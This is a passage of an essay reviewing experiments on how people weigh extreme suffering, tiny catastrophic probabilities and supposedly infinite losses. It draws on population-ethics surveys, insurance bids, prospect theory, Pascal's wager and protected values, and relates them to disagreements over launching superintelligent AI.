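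People who have experienced severe pain can disagree about whether death is better than extreme suffering. A commenter on Alexander's survey used to want to go on living regardless of suffering, but changed their mind after developing an excruciating nerve disease. *The Planet of You*, a thought experiment on the EA Forum, offers a choice between immediate painless death and fifty years as ten copies of yourself, some as happy as you have ever been and the rest suffering as badly as you ever have. A reader who had also had severe nerve pain said they would accept the fifty years even if all ten copies suffered.

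### How many happy people make up for one in torment?

Alexander's respondents answered only for themselves. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments asking 5,776 people, mostly Americans recruited online, about whole populations. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if someone were torturing them. Participants said what percentage had to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not.

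The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each tortured one. Participants who instead imagined lives mixing both feelings wanted about 75% of the time to be happy.

For the next experiment, the researchers introduced a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column of the table shows how many happy people someone would require if they added up the numbers on this scale, counting "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

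| Happiness | Suffering | Average share that had to be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Number needed if we add up the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 | 100 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 | 1 |

Participants paid attention to intensity, but far less than the scale implies. On average, they would accept a world in which 18% of people endured the worst suffering imaginable and the rest felt slightly better than neutral. They also wanted most people to be in the greatest possible bliss to make up for a minority who felt slightly bad. Hardly anyone would defend both judgments after comparing them. It seems more likely that people picked a percentage that sounded like a comfortable majority and adjusted it a little for intensity.

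People might have wanted more happiness because they imagined the suffering as more intense. To test this, the researchers described mild happiness and mild suffering as equally intense, and added that a person who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. Participants who accepted this still wanted about 61% of people to be happy, or roughly 1.5 happy people per unhappy one. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

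The averages can hide large disagreements. If one person answers 51% and another 99%, their average is 75%, which implies a ratio of three to one, although their own ratios are about one to one and 99 to one. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* reports two reviews of the experiments, and one reviewer objects that such an average may not represent any actual person's view.

### The same question in other words

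When Caviola and colleagues changed the question, the extra weight on suffering sometimes disappeared. In two experiments, participants rated how much adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person improved or worsened a world. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.6 and adding an unhappy one scored 2.4. Both ratings are about 1.6 points from the neutral 4, so participants thought adding the happy person was as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. A seven-point scale can't show a hundredfold difference, but it could easily have shown a twofold or threefold one.

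A third wording shifted the answers the other way. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a pilot study in which 172 people could push a button to create a new world. On average, they would push it only if the world had roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In the extended version of Bostrom's model, raising the ratio from 3 to 100 lowers the tolerable chance of 1,400 years of misery from 22% to less than 1%.

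Part of the explanation may be that people are stricter about creating suffering themselves than about judging a world that already exists. If so, the button question is the better guide to AI, since somebody has to decide to launch the AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding an unhappy person to an empty world also creates suffering.

Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same paper accurately, because they rely on different experiments in it. The philosopher William MacAskill relied on the ratings of added people when he reported that the public's judgments were symmetrical. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that other experiments in the paper found the opposite.

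The economist Stijn Bruers, the other reviewer, thinks the wording of the first experiments may have created the asymmetry. Participants said what share of people had to be happy for a world to be "overall positive". If the researchers had asked when a world becomes overall negative, people might have required 75% to be unhappy, which would make the weights equal. This is a good suggestion, though the question did explain that "positive" meant it was better for the world to exist than not. Nobody seems to have run the reversed version, and Reinstein found no follow-up studies when he looked.

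Population size matters too. Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between civilisations that differed only in how many people lived in them. When the inhabitants were happy, people preferred a population of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. They always preferred the smaller civilisation if its inhabitants were unhappy, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes that the public would rather prevent an enormous miserable population than create an enormous happy one, which would make s-risks a mainstream concern.

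The conclusion is plausible but needs better evidence. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the researchers had ruled it out. The median participant also wanted an unhappy civilisation to have 100 members instead of none, which is hard to explain if they were trying to minimise suffering.

### Can any amount of happiness balance torture?

Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh being burned alive. Someone might hold this view because they think pain is by nature stronger than pleasure. In animals, the worst pains seem more intense than the greatest pleasures. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests this evolved because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a single moment, but can gain at most a chance of one pregnancy or a rise in status.

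Tomasik thinks that preventing extreme suffering would still take priority even if someone designed a mind whose bliss was as intense as torture. He imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with feelings of equal strength. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and suspects that at least half of people would agree. Going by the symmetrical ratings from Caviola's experiments, the average participant should press it, since two happy people would outweigh one unhappy one. But going by the pilot study with its own button, they shouldn't press it, since two happy people would be far too few.

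The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Tomasik replaces other people's tastes with his own. Ord argues that if someone would judge that the bliss made up for the torture, we have no more business overruling them than calling mushrooms bad for people who like them. Tomasik answers that such a person has no single judgment to respect, because during the torture they would give up all future happiness to make it stop, and during the bliss they might accept endless suffering to make it continue. He argues that nobody can judge impartially between these two states, so he sides with the person in agony.

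This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts a choice made in comfort. But it also means that Tomasik chooses to prioritize suffering rather than deriving that priority from the sufferer's own scale, and someone else could side with the person in bliss.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explores a more formal route to a similar conclusion in *The weight of suffering* (2022). Leaving out its more technical assumptions, the argument goes roughly like this:

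1. However many happy lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse overall if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad.
2. Some amount of terrible suffering is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
3. That suffering is therefore also too bad for any number of happy lives to make up for.

Anyone who thinks happiness can always balance suffering must reject one of the first two steps or an assumption behind them. The second step is easier to reject because it implies that some number of people in agony is worse than a trillion trillion lives of mild misery. People who think small harms add up will deny this.

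Many people seem to share Tomasik's intuition when the suffering is their own. *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* (Reducing Suffering, 2015) asked 99 respondents to imagine a genie offering them extra years of happy, youthful life if they first burned in petrol for one minute. About 45% refused any number of years. Even someone who asks for only one year in return considers a minute of burning about half a million times as bad as a minute of happy life is good.

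Tomasik points out that some people may not have trusted the genie, or may have thought that their burns would never heal. One of the possible answers also went up to a trillion trillion trillion years, which could have made fifteen years look small. Percentages push people toward smaller ratios, because a participant in Caviola's first experiment would have had to ask for 99.9998% of people to be happy to express a ratio of half a million to one. So we shouldn't treat either ratio, three or half a million, as the weight that people really give to torture.

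### Gambling with one's own life and with other people's

None of these surveys asked people to compare risks of death for themselves and for society. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to make this comparison. The sample broadly matched the UK population in age, sex and party support. The researchers described five lives, ranging from one with a perfect job, close family and plenty of sport to one of illness, poverty and constant loneliness. Participants chose between one life for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one.

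In the gamble that included death, people could keep the worst of the five lives or risk death for a chance at the second worst, in which they had a badly paid job and were often lonely. The risk of death started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the person accepted. People made this choice first as patients and later as policymakers whose decision to accept would kill that share of the population, possibly including themselves.

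The researchers then divided the loss from death by the gain from the better life. This ratio equals (1 − r)/r in the threshold formula, so we can convert it back into the highest risk a person would accept.

| | Ratio for oneself | Acceptable risk | Ratio as policymaker | Acceptable share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder quartile | 0.4 | over 50% | 2.2 | about 32% |
| Median | 2.2 | about 32% | 30.6 | about 3% |
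| More cautious quartile | 30.6 | about 3% | 315 | about 0.3% |

The median person would therefore take about ten times as much risk with their own life as with everyone's. Political views made no difference.

Some participants refused to let even one person in a million die, which the researchers recorded as infinite aversion. These participants might have accepted one death in ten million, so their refusal doesn't prove that their aversion was infinite. The researchers also left out states worse than death, so death had to be the lowest point on everyone's scale.

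### The same probabilities, different scales

When Cooper's participants answered as policymakers, the middle half of their thresholds ranged from about 0.3% to 32%, a hundredfold difference among people who all knew the same odds. Aaronson's 2% and Barnett's 15% both fall within this range. The benefit in the survey was much smaller than what AI might bring, and a policy that certainly kills 3% of people is not the same as a 3% chance of killing everyone. But the spread suggests that Aaronson and Barnett could agree on every fact about AI and still give thresholds as far apart as 2% and 15%.

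For outcomes worse than death, the possible disagreement is larger still. Suppose death is worth 0, life now 0.1 and a very good AI future 1, and that launching AI carries a 10% risk of extinction. Let y be the chance of a hell that is h times as bad as the good future is good. Launching is worthwhile if

(0.9 − y) − h × y > 0.1,

so y has to be below 0.8/(1 + h). If people feel about the good and terrible AI futures as they do about heaven and hell, we can take h from their answers to Alexander's question.

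| Chance of heaven they demand | How bad hell is (h) | Highest tolerable chance of hell from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No worse than death | 80% or more |
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.8% |
| 99.9999% | about a million | about 1 in 1.25 million |
| 100% | No limit | None |

Two people can agree that the chance of hell is 1% and still disagree about whether to launch, without either having neglected anything. The one who answered 90% should launch, and the one who answered 99% should refuse.

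How much weight a person gives to suffering can even reverse their priorities. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus compares how much more good than bad someone expects in the future with how much more weight they give to the bad. Suppose two people both expect a thousand times as much good as bad. If the first gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, the future is still well worth having, so extinction would be a great loss. If the second gives it ten thousand times the weight, the expected suffering outweighs the happiness, and they should worry about s-risks first.

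Different scales could therefore explain almost any disagreement about AI, so we should be careful with that explanation. Changing the wording of a question moved the average ratio from 3 to 100, and people who chose death over suffering in one of Alexander's questions often chose suffering in the next. We should attribute a dispute about AI to different scales only if both people have answered questions about the same hell and the same good future, in more than one wording, and their answers still differ.

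## Experiments on small chances of large losses

Two people can agree on how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they would be, and still disagree about AI because they treat small probabilities differently. One may ignore a 1% chance while the other reacts as if it were 10%. Experiments, mostly with small amounts of money, have found both reactions and give some idea of when to expect each.

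### Insurance against a 1% loss

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%, so the expected loss ranged from 4 cents to $3.60. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the bids split into two clusters. Some people bid nothing, and others bid much more than 4 cents.

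Few people care much about $4, so a second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%. The bids split again and were still split after 50 rounds. People may not have learned much from the rounds, because there is about a 60% chance that a 1% event never happens in 50 rounds.

Averages are misleading when answers split like this. If half the participants bid nothing and half bid 80 cents, the average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss, even though nobody bid that amount.

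The split also appears with larger stakes and smaller probabilities. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe (Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses), so this evidence suggests that people will neglect it somewhat less and worry about it more than they would with a known risk of the same size.

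Homeowners often decline flood and earthquake insurance, even at a discount. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* points out that people who maximise expected utility should generally want such insurance at a fair price. Yet some people will pay a great deal to avoid living near hazardous waste, which may be less dangerous to them than a flood. The field evidence is harder to interpret than the bids, because a homeowner without flood insurance may be short of cash or expect government help after a flood.

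In laboratory studies from the 1970s, described in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that people ignore any danger whose probability is below some threshold. This threshold differs from the acceptable-risk threshold because a person who ignores a danger for being improbable doesn't consider how bad it is.

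Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, argue that such a cutoff can be sensible because finding out about a risk takes time and effort. Suppose a homeowner guesses that a flood has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying her $200,000 house this year. Her expected loss is only $20, so she may reasonably not spend an evening checking the figure. If the true chance is one in 100, her expected loss is $2,000, but she doesn't learn this because she never checks. In *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), they treat this time and effort as the reason people who maximise expected utility may still go uninsured.

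This explanation may still apply to extinction, even though the loss is so large that a tiny chance of it should justify an evening's reading. The homeowner can buy insurance once she knows the risk, but an ordinary person who learns that AI is dangerous can do little more than vote or write to a politician. They could leave extinction out of their thinking because the information would be useless to them. This excuse is much weaker for someone who runs an AI company, because they can act on what they learn.

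### How much weight a small chance gets

Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people instead act as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which usually exceeds the probability when the probability is low. This could explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

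Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later gave the weights a formula:

w(p) = p<sup>a</sup> / (p<sup>a</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>.

If a = 1, the weight equals the probability. They estimated a = 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance, p<sup>a</sup> is about 0.042 and (1 − p)<sup>a</sup> is about 0.993. The sum of these terms, 1.035, raised to the power of 1/0.69 is about 1.05, so the weight is 0.042/1.05, or 4%. A person with this weight reacts to a 1% chance of a loss as if it were a 4% chance.

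| Chance of the loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% |

The table doesn't apply to everyone. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities and so either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. A smooth curve can't describe both reactions. It fits people who take the small chance into account, like the high bidders in the insurance experiments, but not those who bid nothing.

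One of the 1979 problems offered a hypothetical choice between a sure loss of 5 and a one in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected losses are equal, but 80% of participants preferred the sure loss. A large replication in 2020 found the same patterns, including the contrast between gains and losses, although Ars Technica's *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that many of the effects were weaker than in the original.

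Decision weights make it harder to infer how bad people consider an AI catastrophe from the risks they refuse. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1% catastrophic risk, which by the threshold formula means they consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. If they gave the catastrophe a weight of 4% and the benefits 96%, however, they would refuse even if it were only 25 times as bad, because 0.04 × 25 is more than 0.96. So some of the people who refuse may overweight the probability rather than dread the outcome more than others do.

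### Reading about a danger and experiencing it

In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that whether people overweight an unlikely event depends on how they learn about it. They gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome at random. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for money, with each point worth two cents.

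| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |

In the first row, most of the students who read the odds paid to avoid the rare loss, and most of those who sampled risked it. The other rows fit the same pattern. In the second row, for example, the rare event is a 20% chance of losing nothing, which attracted the students who read the odds more than those who sampled.

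The main reason is that students often clicked too few times to see the rare loss. They typically clicked about 15 times in total, or around seven times on each button. A loss with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven clicks 48% of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>), so a student could easily choose the gamble without knowing that the loss existed. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble in the first row, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also relied more on their latest clicks, which were unlikely to include a rare event.

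The size of the gap depends on the options people choose between. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. On their simpler measure, the gap averaged about 10 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. It also grew as the rare event became rarer. The largest cause was that people saw only small samples of outcomes, but some of the gap remained when the frequencies they saw were accurate.

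The disasters people underweight are mostly ones that haven't happened to them yet. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap*, discuss analyses that used only the outcomes people had seen. In those analyses, people overweighted rare events whether they had read about them or experienced them, and did so more strongly after experience.

Experience can also change how people respond to odds they already know. Erev reviews an experiment in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* in which people were told the odds and chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they were almost evenly divided. Within about five rounds of starting to see the result of each choice, 65% preferred the gamble. Erev describes their attitude as "it won't happen to me".

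Doctors and parents can differ in the same way. A parent who reads that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 may worry a lot, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure worries less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Exploring Mind* suggests that this helps explain why experts and the public often perceive risks differently. Hundreds of vaccinations are too few to judge a one in 14,000 risk, though the doctor may still be right to recommend the vaccine.

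### When the probability stops mattering

Unlike people who leave a disaster out of their thinking, some people imagine it so vividly that they hardly notice how unlikely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, named this "probability neglect". These people neglect the disaster's probability, not the disaster itself, so they would normally refuse a gamble with a horrible outcome.

The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance, so people offered only 1.4 times as much to avoid a danger 99 times as likely. When the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, they offered 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance.

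In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they chose, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat any of the 2001 work. The failure counts against the general theory, but it doesn't test the shock result, and choices about a kiss are weak evidence of how people weigh catastrophes.

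Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked law students in Chicago and at Harvard what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, and others read that it was gruesome and intensely painful and would eat away at their internal organs. The medians were the same at both universities:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
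|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| One in 1,000,000 | $25 | $200 |

When the risk was described plainly, students were willing to pay four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. When it was described gruesomely, they were willing to pay more to remove the smaller risk. That result is probably due to chance, since some of the groups at Harvard had fewer than 20 people. I wouldn't rely much on this study alone.

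Studies of medical side effects provide better evidence because they compare choices made by the same person. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, 2014) first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia, depression and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of gambles in which the probabilities were the same but each side effect was replaced by losing the amount they had named for it. If those amounts reflected how bad the side effects seemed to them, the two sets of choices should have matched, but on average the students reversed 46% of their choices.

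In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) then gave 82 students many more choices to find out what rule each followed. One possible rule was minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad, whatever the odds. Some students saw only the side effects, without the amounts they had named. When these students chose between drugs, minimax best described 31% of them, another 29% seemed to weigh the side effects by probability, and neither rule described the remaining 40%. When they chose between money losses, minimax best described none of them. Most of these students therefore didn't clearly ignore probability, even for side effects as bad as memory loss.

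A person who used minimax to decide about AI would refuse to launch it if launching could lead to hell and staying as we are could not. They would refuse whether the chance of hell was one in ten or one in a trillion. They may simply be ignoring the odds, though we could easily mistake this for a belief that hell is infinitely bad.

Vivid details can also change how people react to an outcome that a researcher names. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention that people offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause of death. So if someone's acceptable risk from AI falls after an interviewer mentions torture, we could test for overreaction by asking again with a much lower chance of torture. Someone who had merely forgotten about torture should then accept more risk, while someone reacting to the image itself will hardly change their answer.

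### How far this applies to AI

These experiments involved a few dollars, imagined shocks and hypothetical drugs, so they are probably only a rough guide to decisions about extinction. The probabilities also differ, since insurance bids split at 1% and people who talk about extinction from AI often name a risk of 5% to 20%. In the first insurance experiment, average bids were close to the expected loss at probabilities above 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a 10% risk a weight of 17%. If someone says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still wants to build it, the insurance experiments give us little reason to think that they ignored extinction because it was improbable. Improbability also can't explain why most of the 27% of American voters who call extinction likely don't treat AI as a top issue.

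The insurance results may apply better to outcomes worse than extinction, which people usually consider much less likely. If someone gives such an outcome a one in 10,000 chance, we might expect some listeners to treat that as zero and others to think of little else. The forum discussions about s-risks contain both reactions. But the people in those discussions also disagreed about how likely and how bad an s-risk would be, whereas everyone in the second insurance experiment faced the same 1% chance of losing $40. So we can't tell from the forum posts whether people reacted differently because they treat small probabilities differently.

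The experiments on experience did include probabilities of 10% and 20%, so the difference in probability is less of a problem there. People can learn about extinction only from descriptions, which should lead them to overweight it. But many people now use AI every day and nothing terrible happens to them. If Erev's results carry over, hundreds of uneventful conversations could make the warnings feel exaggerated.

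The students in Haifa sampled the same gamble that they would later play for money, whereas people who use chatbots today have no experience of superintelligence. Even Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. A safe year with today's models is therefore weak evidence about later ones, though it should count somewhat against predictions that models this capable would already be killing people.

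There is also some evidence that familiarity has not made people complacent. The share of Americans who, unprompted, list AI among the most likely causes of extinction has grown several-fold since 2022, while chatbots became part of ordinary life. The people who build AI have more experience of it without a catastrophe than anyone, and several of them still estimate the risk at 10% or more. These numbers might be even higher without that experience, or people may state a risk they no longer feel. Coxon's remark that many colleagues at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes would fit the second possibility.

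People who compare AI with a future of nuclear weapons, pandemics and old age are choosing between two gambles, not between a gamble and a sure thing. In Wulff and colleagues' data, the gap between description and experience almost vanished for such choices. Tiede and colleagues tested a closer match to the AI case, in which people chose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled. They found no difference in how people weighted the probabilities of the two options, and no general preference for either. If the same is true of AI, a person who has lived in the present world and only read about superintelligence needn't be biased for or against the launch.

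Nobody appears to have run these experiments on risks from AI. A researcher could ask each person what benefit they would demand to accept a 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% chance of extinction, then repeat the questions for endless torture. Someone who demands roughly the same benefit at every probability is ignoring the odds. If a person demands a large benefit at 1% but none at 0.1%, they probably stop considering the outcome below some cutoff.

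## People who hold that an outcome is infinitely bad

A person who refuses a gamble at any odds may have stopped noticing the odds, or may believe the worst outcome is infinitely bad. Many Christians and Muslims have long believed something like this about eternal damnation, and their behavior is some evidence of whether anyone can live by such a belief.

### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer even if you doubt that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reduces his main argument to a table with one infinite entry and three others that can be any finite numbers.

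| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God is worth

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞,

while wagering against God is worth some finite amount. It makes no difference how small p is, as long as it is above zero.

Pascal's infinite prize is heaven, and scholars disagree about whether he thought hell was infinitely bad. He wrote that God's justice to the damned is "less vast" than his mercy to the saved, which suggests a finite hell. If we set f₂ at minus infinity anyway, we get a version of the wager that applies to AI. Suppose launching superintelligence has some chance of leading to endless torture and not launching it has none. Launching is then infinitely bad, even if it would greatly improve medicine.

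A strict atheist who puts p at exactly zero can escape the argument, because by the usual convention zero times infinity is zero. To escape it the same way, someone who wants to launch AI would have to be just as certain that it can't lead to hell, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

Another response is that the other choice may also have an infinite result. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards the rest. A less exotic possibility is enough in the case of AI. If a dictator might one day torture people forever in a world that refused superintelligence, refusing is infinitely bad too.

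### Do believers act as if hell were infinitely bad?

If hell is infinitely bad and every theft makes a person slightly more likely to go there, no believer should steal anything. Many believers steal anyway, but they might steal less than other people.

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared the shares of people who believed in heaven and in hell with official rates of ten crimes, from homicide to car theft, in 67 countries. The figures on belief came from surveys of 143,197 people between 1981 and 2007. Belief in hell predicted less crime and belief in heaven predicted more, with standardised coefficients of −1.94 and +1.96. So if belief in hell is one standard deviation higher and belief in heaven stays the same, the predicted crime rate is almost two standard deviations lower. The pattern held after controlling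 for income, inequality, imprisonment, religious attendance and other factors.

The coefficients can be this large only because the two beliefs rise and fall together. Each one estimates how crime differs when one belief changes and the other doesn't, which is rare among countries. If both beliefs rise by one standard deviation, the predicted changes almost cancel out (1.96 − 1.94 = 0.02), so the model doesn't predict less crime in a country with more believers in both heaven and hell. The study is about the gap between the two beliefs, which ranged from roughly zero to 40 percentage points.

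Rees (2012), in *Does belief in a compassionate god increase murder rates?*, objects that very different countries can have the same gap. A country where 95% believe in heaven and 50% in hell scores the same as one where 50% believe in heaven and 5% in hell. He wonders whether belief in a compassionate God is what raises crime, but thinks the data have too many problems to support strong conclusions.

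National figures can also be misleading about individuals. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *belief in hell is associated with lower crime rates* (2012) that rich Americans go to church about as often as poor ones, which a comparison of rich and poor states would not reveal. Similarly, countries with more believers in hell could have less crime even if those believers were no more honest than their neighbours. Shariff and Rhemtulla accept this limitation, and also that a correlation can't establish a cause.

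They put some weight on laboratory experiments. In one, Christians spent ten minutes writing about God or another person and then paid themselves for solving anagrams. On average, those who had written about a forgiving God overpaid themselves by nearly two dollars, while the other groups did so by less than 50 cents. The experiment couldn't show whether a punishing God makes people more honest, because the comparison group already stole almost nothing.

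Later work hasn't settled the matter. Shariff and four co-authors asked the journal to withdraw their 2020 paper on religiosity and violent crime after readers raised concerns about its contents and data, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Retraction of Clark et al. (2020)*. The retraction doesn't affect the 2012 study, but it is another reason to be wary of comparing whole countries.

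Even if we take the 2012 result at face value, the threat of hell deters people about as well as a severe prison sentence might, which is far less than we would expect of an infinite loss. Believers' doubts don't explain this on Pascal's arithmetic, because a 1% chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. A doubter who steals must be treating hell as finitely bad, rounding its probability down to zero, or not calculating expected utility at all.

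Confidence of salvation better explains how people can consistently think hell is infinitely bad and still steal. If they are sure that God has already forgiven them, they believe stealing adds no risk of hell. This explanation requires complete certainty too, but many believers would claim to have it. It also fits Shariff and Rhemtulla's suggestion that belief in divine forgiveness weakens the deterrent.

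Others may not have hell in mind when they are tempted. In *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, Shariff and Aknin (2014) found that belief in hell is associated with lower happiness and life satisfaction, both between countries and between individuals. They also ran an experiment that reminded people of heaven or hell, and concluded that the distress hell causes is the main reason for these differences. So the belief affects how people feel. But if a reminder is enough to change their feelings, they presumably weren't thinking about hell just before it.

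The surveys behind the crime study only asked people to say yes or no to whether they believed in each of several things, so we can't tell from them how common each explanation is. To interpret a believer's conduct, we would need to know how likely they think they are to go to hell and how much they think a particular sin adds to that risk. Without that, we can infer as little from a theft about how bad the believer thinks hell is as we can from an inattentive pedestrian crossing the road about how bad they think death is.

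### Values that people say they would never trade

Non-religious people also say that no benefit could justify some losses, which might include wiping out a species or cutting down an ancient forest. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) gives these views their name and proposes that they come from rules about what one may do, rather than from a judgment of how bad the result is.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes two findings that support this. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. They also say that one shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor any tree. Someone who cared only about how much forest survives would say neither.

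In one experiment, Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold these values by asking them to think of a benefit that would justify each of several forbidden acts. The share of values that people protected fell from 48% to 34%, but it stayed at about 46% for acts the researchers hadn't asked the same people to reconsider. It seems that many people had never looked for an exception until asked, and that finding one didn't lead them to look for others.

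Another experiment lowered the probability of the harm. Forty-nine people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The harms ranged from a stomach ache for one in a million people who ate the wheat to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain. A value counted as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or unacceptable even then.

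| Chance of the harm | Approved, value not protected | Approved, value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

In 43% of the protected cases, people approved a wheat with a one in ten million chance of harm, then said on the next screen that they would accept no harm at all. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat such a small chance as zero. Doing so is convenient but fails if the risks add up. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a million could take a one in two million risk a million times, and would then face a 39% chance of the disaster.

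Rounding down can't explain everything. In a further experiment, people with protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held", were also less willing to act when the harm would happen 125 times instead of once. If they considered the loss of one species infinitely bad, losing 125 would be no worse to them.

That description fits some answers better than others. A few people protected the public even against the one-in-a-million stomach ache, and it's hard to believe they considered it infinitely bad. But in more than half the protected cases, people turned the wheat down at odds of one in ten million, despite a guaranteed benefit. Other researchers have also found protected values to be less fragile. In a later paper also called *Protected Values*, people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the researchers framed the choice, while the framing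 easily swayed people with few. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports that the apparent indifference to quantity showed up with one method of asking but not in the same way with another.

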